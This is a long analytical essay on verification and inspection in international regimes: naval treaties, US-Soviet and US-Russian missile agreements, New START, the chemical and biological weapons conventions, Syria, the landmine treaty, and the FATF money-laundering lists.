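According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq would have accepted full inspection if inspection had carried no such risk, and there would have been no war. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for their account of Saddam's motives. Some American officials wanted to remove him for other reasons, and Iraq planned to resume its programmes, which would have made any deal fragile.

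Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and journalists could count them, so the Washington and London naval treaties used no inspectors. Limits on air and land forces would have needed inspection, because aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production and conscription gave countries a large reserve of trained men.

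Allied inspectors had already supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted this had worked. But Britain did not want foreigners to discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

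The lack of inspection allowed some cheating, as the oversized warships *Lexington*, *Saratoga* and *Atago* show. The British Admiralty accepted that spies could miss a small excess in tonnage but expected them to notice a large one.

During the Cold War, better satellites made some inspections unnecessary. In 1964, Washington proposed a freeze on missiles and other strategic weapons, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials also privately doubted whether they could let Soviet inspectors into US plants. By the 1972 interim agreement, satellites could count missile silos but could not see the missiles inside, so negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles.

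Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself, so negotiators settled on less access. At the Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was an SS-20 without revealing the technical details of the SS-25.

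This is good evidence that careful design can make inspection less dangerous. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev's government had also decided that the Soviet military was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The agreement therefore needed a change in Soviet politics as well as a well-designed sensor.

Governments are not always sincere when they object to inspection or propose it. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself because it expected Moscow to refuse and look unreasonable. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments also use arms control to gain an advantage, and finds this motive alongside the pursuit of stability and disarmament in the Nixon administration's negotiations over missile defence. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. Their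 point is reasonable but incomplete, because the rival must also accept the deal.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures. The treaty the three countries signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspectors were not needed, but left underground tests legal.

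Daley describes the figures of seven and three inspections as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Seismologists had not calculated that seven were enough and three too few. If there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a bomb test, seven random inspections would have a 14 percent chance of finding it, and three would have a 6 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and a state that tested repeatedly would run a higher risk of being caught. Still, the difference between the two offers seems small compared with what the negotiators gave up. The Soviet Union regarded compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage, so it had a reason to resist each extra visit that was unrelated to testing.

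### Which technologies allow inspection

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, asked whether some technologies are easier to control than others. They examined 24 military technologies and split some into periods, which gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on two characteristics.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but an armed drone may look like a commercial one. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier for the inspected state because inspectors can learn much about its other weapons and industries.

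| Example | Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Episodes of this kind | What states agreed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from 1970 | Yes | No | 2 | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | 6 | The NPT, with inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | 16 | The naval treaties, without inspectors |
| Space technology from 1970 | No | Yes | 5 | No ban on anti-satellite weapons |

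Civilian nuclear plants are hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons programme, but inspecting them is relatively safe because they reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft. With space technology, civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart, and inspection could reveal more about a country's other military capabilities. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s satellites served conventional armed forces as well as commercial customers. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon, and the United States could not find a way to prove that it was harmless.

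Vaynman and Volpe also put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology in this last group, and expect AI to join them. Only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count in favour of their theory because it has serious verification problems. But if a treaty without verification and the absence of a treaty both support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

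The coding of chemical and biological technology is also open to challenge. Vaynman and Volpe describe the two similarly, as weapons for a few specialised units, based on science used throughout the civilian economy. Yet they class chemical technology as narrowly used, because of its limited military role, and biotechnology since 1953 as widely used. If they gave more weight to the civilian chemical industry, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections, would move into the group where they expect agreements to fail. They have an argument for their choice, since governments probably fear for their military secrets more than for trade secrets. But the coders knew which treaties existed, which may have influenced close decisions.

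The two studies explain the 1972 missile agreement differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. The two changes happened at about the same time, and satellites were useful partly because they could see the silos. With so few cases, researchers can't say how much each change mattered.

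### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, shows how rivals can let inspectors count weapons without showing them everything. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on a missile, so the treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and their hosts opened its front section. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors could still count them. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces twice a year.

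The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. Lewis and Stein (2022), in *New New START or New Finish?*, asked how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war.

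Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases, and said it was absurd to let Americans inspect such sites. His objection closely resembles the fear in Coe and Vaynman's model. Russia may also have wanted to pressure Washington over Ukraine, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits, but the United States could no longer check the number of warheads on individual missiles.

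New START expired in February 2026. According to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Russia and the United States had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Russia had offered to keep the limits for longer, but the United States declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China.

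China has little reason to join an agreement limiting nuclear weapons, because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Better inspection methods would not solve this, because the three governments disagree about whether they want limits at all.

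### Why doubt can help negotiators

Rivals sometimes change their minds about inspection, and domestic politics may explain when. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that such agreements become more likely when political upheaval, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes a government less sure what its rival will do.

Vaynman describes two paths to an agreement with monitoring, "risking" and "hedging". In risking, a government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat probably won't negotiate, but if a new leader takes over there and the estimate falls to 50 percent, a deal with intrusive inspection may be worth the risk. In hedging, a government that was confident of its rival's restraint becomes less so, and replaces an informal understanding with a written agreement and light monitoring.

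The 1987 missile treaty fits the idea of risking. In September of that year, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate, yet in December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with intrusive inspections. The example also bears on the selection problem, because if governments sign some treaties while seriously doubting that the other side will comply, high compliance cannot be explained solely by their choosing partners they already trust.

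The weakness of the theory is that leaders change and people protest in most decades, so almost any agreement will follow some upheaval. A fair test has to include the many upheavals that produced no agreement. Russia and the United States have also faced much uncertainty since 2022, but New START still expired without a replacement.

### How much do violations matter?

Inspection will never catch everything, so it matters how much cheating an agreement can survive. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, every peacetime arms agreement between equals has been violated. If that is even roughly right, perfect compliance cannot explain why some agreements succeeded and others failed.

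Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that violations need not end an agreement or prevent new ones. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it still negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and START with the United States before the dispute was resolved. A flawed agreement can also remain useful. The United States suspected from at least 2010 that Russia was violating the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory. Yet its own flights produced valuable information about Russian activity around Ukraine in 2014, and it could share that information without exposing its intelligence sources.

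Egel and Vaynman give a weaker example when they say that Soviet violations did not cause SALT II to collapse. The United States never ratified that agreement, and Reagan cited Soviet violations when he stopped observing its limits in 1986. The United States also left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019 because Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile. *Arms Control*, a Hudson Institute commentary, objects that staying in a violated treaty benefits the violator, which gets its weapons while the other side follows the rules.

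Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that this objection is serious when the prize for cheating is large. In the numerical example, if the prize fell from 10 to 4, B would have no reason to cheat even if A could not detect the work before it succeeded. Ten hidden warheads would matter a great deal under a ban but very little if each side already had 1,550. Strict limits therefore need better inspection than loose ones, and a government can safely overlook a small breach as long as it would notice a large one in time to respond.

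Past compliance disputes also suggest that politics matters more than technique. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) draws this conclusion from American and Soviet, later Russian, experience with three treaties, and finds that the main factor was whether the parties still thought arms control made them safer. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 was a violation, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences. New START had a much better compliance record in its first decade, but that did not secure inspectors' access to Russia once the two governments were on opposite sides of a war.

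## Weapons bans with and without inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention ban related weapons and have almost the same members, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. The chemical ban has the better record on stockpiles, because inspectors watched members destroy everything they had declared. But it does not have a better record on attacks, as it should if inspection is what makes a ban work. Syria killed people with sarin and chlorine after joining, whereas no investigation has confirmed that any state has used biological weapons in war since the biological ban took effect in 1975.

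### Declarations, schedules and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so members may use chlorine to treat water but not to fill bombs. Members must declare any weapons they hold, any plants that made them, and the parts of their chemical industry that could make them. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules.

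| Category | Example | Peaceful uses | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | No more than 1 tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants declare small quantities and accept regular inspection |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |
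| Other organic chemicals | Many | Ordinary industry | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year |

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and check that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Before the pandemic they inspected about 240 industrial sites a year, of the roughly 5,000 open to inspection. At that rate an average site could expect a visit about every 20 years, though inspectors go far more often to sites that handle the more dangerous chemicals. Inspections probably make it risky to produce nerve agent in bulk at a declared factory, but they would do little to stop a state from making a few grams for an assassination in an undeclared laboratory.

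The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. *Governing dual-use technologies* explains that any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, at as little as 12 hours' notice, and that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and has up to four and a half days to let the inspectors inside, during which they watch the exits. These concessions address the fear that inspectors will learn military secrets.

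No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that a government would have to reveal some of its intelligence to say where to look. Another is the risk of finding nothing. Suppose an accuser is 70 percent sure that a site holds illegal weapons, and inspectors would have a 50 percent chance of finding them if they were there. There would then be a 65 percent chance that the inspectors found nothing. If that happened, the accuser should still think there was about a 54 percent chance that the site held illegal weapons, but the host would announce that inspectors had cleared it, and might request an inspection in return.

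Governments have preferred quieter methods to demanding an inspection. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, for example, the British government invited OPCW experts to test samples in Britain. The power to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can show that it does. Each year without a request also makes the first one politically harder to make.

### Destroying the stockpiles

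Inspection achieved most at the destruction plants. OPCW inspectors monitored them around the clock, checked the munitions that went in and confirmed the destruction of the toxic agent. Workers at Blue Grass in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of agent (OPCW, 2023).

Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so two rivals held more than nine-tenths of the total. The convention originally gave them ten years to destroy these weapons. The ban worked as a phase-out, like the one for ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States finished 16 years after its first deadline, but the delay hardly reduced the value of destroying the weapons.

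It is less clear how much of this the convention caused. In 1985 Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, although that agreement never took effect. The United States would therefore probably have made large cuts without the convention. The convention probably mattered more in Russia, which was short of money in the 1990s. Western governments helped pay to destroy the Russian weapons, and they might not have done so without inspectors to confirm that the weapons were gone.

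### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves each member to police its own compliance. It has 189 members and a support unit of four people, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The OPCW, by comparison, has about 500 staff. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate, but any permanent member can veto the request. Russia requested an investigation in 2022 over its allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

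The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments began to grasp the size of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

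In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites under an arrangement between the governments. Their visits give some evidence of what inspectors might have found. The experts saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, including chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, but their hosts denied everything. The visits raised strong suspicions but produced no proof that the Soviet government had to accept. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme the following year.

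### The failed protocol and the current talks

From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. Some delegates wanted to continue. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, observes that they could have if the talks had not required consensus.

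Instead, members exchange annual reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. Fewer than half filed a report in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence building measures*, and the convention has no formal capacity to analyse the reports. In 2024, about 60 percent of members (113) filed one, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The reports contain too little detail for anyone to judge compliance.

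Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By late August 2026 negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no part of the text is binding until every member accepts the whole. Iran and Russia have raised the main objections, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and the United States has questioned the wording on legally binding verification.

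The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Agreement on the draft would not change that soon, because the draft proposes a further working group on verification. It would also create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote cooperation.

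### Does inspection explain the difference?

Biological weapons are harder to inspect than chemical weapons, which is one reason the treaty banning them has no inspectors. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to affect a battle, and making that much requires particular ingredients, corrosion-resistant equipment and storage. But bacteria multiply, and a single gram that doubled every half hour would become a tonne in ten hours, given enough nutrients and tank space. A state could therefore destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards. The IAEA's accounting method for plutonium does not work for material that grows. The tanks can also be used to make vaccines, so finding them would not prove that a state was making weapons.

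Companies also took different sides. American chemical manufacturers helped to design the inspection rules, hosted trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol because a visitor might learn a valuable process by looking at the equipment. The selection problem arises again here, because states adopted inspection where it was easier and where industry accepted it, and a ban with those advantages might have done fairly well even without inspection.

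Military usefulness probably explains the pattern of attacks better than inspection does. Neither gas nor germs are much use to a modern army fighting another, because trained troops with masks and suits can survive gas, and germs take days to act and may infect the attacker's own side. But gas kills quickly and terrifies civilians who have no protection, so it can help a government that is fighting rebels in its own cities.

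Inspection has clearly given governments good evidence that the declared chemical stocks are gone. They have nothing comparable for biological weapons, and the United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies. CBW Events nonetheless gives the biological convention much of the credit for these weapons never becoming as widespread as many people feared. That could be right, but those fears are weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, and the weapons' drawbacks may have put most governments off.

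### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed them within a year, during a civil war. The threat of force seems to have been essential, since Syria had refused to join for two decades.

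Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. OPCW specialists compared it with samples, documents and interviews and raised 26 issues. They had settled only 7 when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In April 2017, a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. A year later, chlorine killed 43 in Douma. Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so even a complete declaration would not have prevented the Douma attack.

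Syria's new government let inspectors search more freely. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors had known for years that something was missing, but they needed a cooperative government to find it. They also need money, and Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

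For years the OPCW's investigators could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to name the attacker. A joint team with the UN had that mandate and blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the convention's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW attribute attacks itself. Its new team has held Syria responsible for several attacks, including the one on Douma, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Members restored those rights in July 2026 because circumstances had changed, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

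The OPCW team published its first findings attributing attacks in 2020, too late to protect anyone in Khan Shaykhun or Douma. The large attacks had already stopped, and Western air strikes and Assad's gains in the war are more likely explanations for that than attribution. But attribution allowed a majority of states to name a violator and penalise it over Russia's objections. Members of the biological convention could not have done the same, because the consensus rule in effect gives each of them a veto. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates raised concerns about this veto again in February 2026.

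Russia has faced penalties too, though mild ones. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, and the Salisbury attack came less than six months later. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the suspected poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). That November, Russia received 46 votes and failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026).

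### Have major powers given up weapons they needed?

Perhaps the strongest states gave up little under either ban. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that major powers have never clearly agreed to hold back a powerful military technology without having a substitute. Nuclear weapons were the substitute for biological weapons. British analysts at the time expected germ warfare to have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". Major powers could sign without verification because a state that cheated would gain little. The ban also kept a cheap weapon away from poorer states.

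The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, need a different explanation. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that neither technology was effective enough to matter when the superpowers gave it up, and that the United States left the missile defence treaty once such defences began to look workable.

The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still built the largest biological weapons programme in history, so its leaders evidently did not see nuclear weapons as a full replacement for biological ones. This complicates the argument that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. It does not help defenders of the ban either, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it.

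The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a stronger counterexample. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and nothing could yet replace them. Yet the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped dozens of large warships, some still under construction, and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. One could answer that the treaty capped battleships rather than banning them, that the navies built more cruisers instead, and that Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

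Those answers are partly persuasive, but they make the argument very hard to refute. If a weapon counts as replaceable whenever states turned to something else, and as ineffective whenever they did not, no treaty could be a counterexample. A proper test would rate each weapon by what officers and officials wrote about it before negotiations began. The argument is still a useful warning, because the clearest successes are bans on weapons that major powers could do without.

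### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines has no inspectorate and relies on members to report their own stocks. More than 160 states joined, and members destroyed over 55 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. All five border Russia, and all cited the greater danger since its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine, also a member, said it was suspending the treaty, which does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war.

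This roughly fits the substitutes argument. Mines are a cheap way for a small army to slow an invasion, and these governments kept the ban only while the threat seemed low. Yet the treaty had changed what they did. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply and now has to acquire new ones. The five also announced their departure and waited out the six-month notice period, although they could have rearmed in secret with little risk of an inspector finding out. Norway, which has a short border with Russia, decided to stay in the treaty.

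None of the five left the chemical or biological weapons conventions, although they faced the same threat from Russia. Their interests may fully explain this, since chemical and biological weapons would do less for their defence than mines. They might also have found it much harder to justify wanting nerve agent to their own voters and allies.

### What a ban adds

People call this reluctance stigma. Syria and Russia both deny using chemical weapons, and no government today openly defends gas as a legitimate weapon. Denial constrains a violator, which has to hide production, cannot train troops openly and cannot easily threaten anyone with the weapon.

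The reaction to violations also seems to have grown stronger. In the 1980s, international law banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. When Iraq gassed Iranian troops and killed thousands of its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja, the Security Council did little. After the Ghouta attack in 2013, Syria had to give up its declared stockpile within a year. The convention may have helped change expectations, but politics also affected the response. Western governments had not wanted Iraq to lose its war with Iran, but they already opposed Assad. Stigma probably matters most when powerful governments have other reasons to act.

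A complete ban also makes evidence easier to judge. An inspector who found one warhead could not tell whether a country was complying with New START, which only capped the number of warheads. Under the chemical convention, 42 undeclared bombs are a violation whatever else the country holds. A defector, a journalist or a hospital with blood samples can therefore expose a breach without anyone counting the entire arsenal. This partly compensates for weak inspection, but it can be slow. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the biological convention.

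The line between permitted and banned work is less clear in biology. The convention allows work on dangerous germs for protective purposes, and a laboratory developing a vaccine may need to grow the same organism that a weapon would contain, so an inspector who found the organism would still have to work out what it was for.

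## Self-reporting, peer review and public ratings

Few regimes can send inspectors to measure plutonium or count warheads. Most rely on governments to report on themselves, on officials from other countries to question those reports, or on an international body to publish ratings. The FATF, which sets the standards against money laundering, uses all three methods. It cannot fine anyone, but a bad rating may still cost a country money.

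### What each kind of transparency reveals

A government that reports on itself can provide information that outsiders could hardly discover, such as how many bank inspectors it employs, which posts are empty and what it plans to do about them. But it chooses what to include, and its report may contain as little information as many of those that states file under the Biological Weapons Convention.

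Peer reviewers from another country might ask how many banks the government's 40 inspectors visited last year, and learn that they visited two. Questions like this expose gaps that the government hid or never noticed, and reviewers who do the same job at home are hard to mislead. But they may be lenient with a colleague who will soon review them.

A foreign bank is unlikely to read a country's self-report or the peer reviewers' questions about it. But if an international body rates the country's bank supervision as "low", the bank can compare it with a hundred other countries in minutes. The rating does not show whether the inspectors lack training, money or political permission. It also gives the government a score to improve, and there may be easier ways to do that than fixing the problem.

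### How the FATF rates countries

The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can safely spend them. According to the anti-corruption research centre U4 (2015), the FATF issued 40 recommendations in 1990 and revised them in 2003. These include making laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF added rules on terrorist financing. It has only about 40 members, but most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards.

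Roughly once a decade, each country undergoes a mutual evaluation. Experts, many of them from other governments, study its laws and then visit. They rate technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and institutions that each recommendation requires, on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They separately rate effectiveness, from "high" to "low", on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and courts confiscate their money. FATF members debate the draft evaluation before publication. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) notes that users of the ratings generally keep the two sets apart and may weight them differently.

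The FATF can put a country with enough bad ratings on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country could be considered for listing if it fell short on 20 of the 40 recommendations or got a "low" rating on six of the 11 outcomes. It normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it.

To leave the grey list, a government has to carry out an agreed plan. Algeria committed to reform in October 2024. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) reports that in February 2026 members judged that Algeria had substantially completed its plan and that assessors should visit to check. The FATF took Algeria off the list that June, according to a notice from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs (2026).

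The "black list" of countries that have serious failings and have not cooperated contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to make banks examine business with Myanmar more closely, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The four countries removed from the grey list on 30 October 2026 were Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

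### Did the lists change the law?

The number of countries with strong laws against financing terrorism rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 some six years later. The FATF started its current lists in February 2010, and Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that they caused much of the increase.

Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had one, compared with about 25 percent of the others, as Morse explained in a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Listed countries were eight times likelier to adopt such a law. This figure must refer to the rate of adoption over time, since eight times 25 percent would exceed 100 percent. If 75 percent of unlisted countries still have no law after 60 months, a rate eight times as high would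 leave 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, of listed countries without one.

The FATF chooses countries for its grey list because their rules are weak, rather than letting them volunteer. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed, but the listed countries then overtook the rest. This makes it hard to argue that the FATF picked countries that were about to reform anyway. However, listing also brings an action plan, deadlines and regular monitoring, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of bad publicity.

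Morse's best evidence that money mattered is that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking was important to them. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF never listed, were slower than some listed countries to adopt comprehensive laws. Both are members and undergo the same evaluations, so peer review alone evidently did not speed them up.

### How banks turn a rating into a cost

Grey-listing does not prohibit any transactions. Any economic harm arises because national regulators require banks to identify their customers and examine risky ones more closely, but don't specify exactly which customers are risky. Fines for weak controls against money laundering came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, according to Morse. Many banks therefore treat a customer's country as one sign of risk, and the FATF's list is easy to include in a risk formula.

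Suppose a bank earns $250,000 a year from clients in a small country. The FATF lists the country, extra checks cost the bank $100,000 a year, and the yearly chance of a $100 million fine rises by 0.2 percentage points, an expected loss of $200,000. The bank would expect to lose $50,000 a year by staying, so it leaves. In a country where it earns $20 million a year, it could pay ten times as much for checks and fines and still make a good profit. These figures are invented, but they show why the same listing can drive banks out of a small economy but do little harm to a large one.

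Banks in small countries usually need accounts at large international banks, called correspondent banks, to send and receive dollars. When correspondent banks close these accounts or add checks, local firms wait longer and pay more. Local banks, which rarely ask for stricter regulation, may then lobby their own government for it. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending changed little when the country first joined the grey list, but dropped sharply after the FATF threatened to move it to a worse category. Companies that handle the money that Filipinos abroad send home became important advocates of reform.

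Researchers disagree about how large these costs usually are. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, uses each country's economic conditions and global trends to estimate what financial inflows would have been without a listing. Actual inflows were lower than that estimate by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, that is $130 million to $260 million a quarter. Inflows also dropped suddenly when a listing was published, which is harder to explain by a slow decline in the economy. When countries left the list, they recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss.

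Several earlier studies found that FATF listing had little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that annual data hid the change and that banks had already adjusted during the evaluation. But some of the studies that did find an effect are fragile too. One estimated that listing cuts cross-border bank liabilities by about 14 percent, but it used only 656 quarterly observations because many countries lacked data on other variables. With a simpler model and 2,680 observations, the fall is under 3 percent and could easily be due to chance. Large banks also consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so the FATF's view of a whole country may add little.

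Governments may therefore fear the lists more than the average cost justifies. That fear would be enough to explain the new laws, though it might fade if finance ministries noticed that neighbouring countries on the lists were doing fine.

### Laws without results

As with ICAO's audits, governments find it easier to pass laws than to enforce them. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records showed that HSBC's Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers revealed routine violations by banks and law firms. The HSBC records date from 2006 and 2007, so they provide little evidence about the lists that began in 2010. Better evidence comes from field experiments in which researchers posed as suspicious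 customers and found that banks often failed to screen them properly. Wealthy countries were among the worst offenders.

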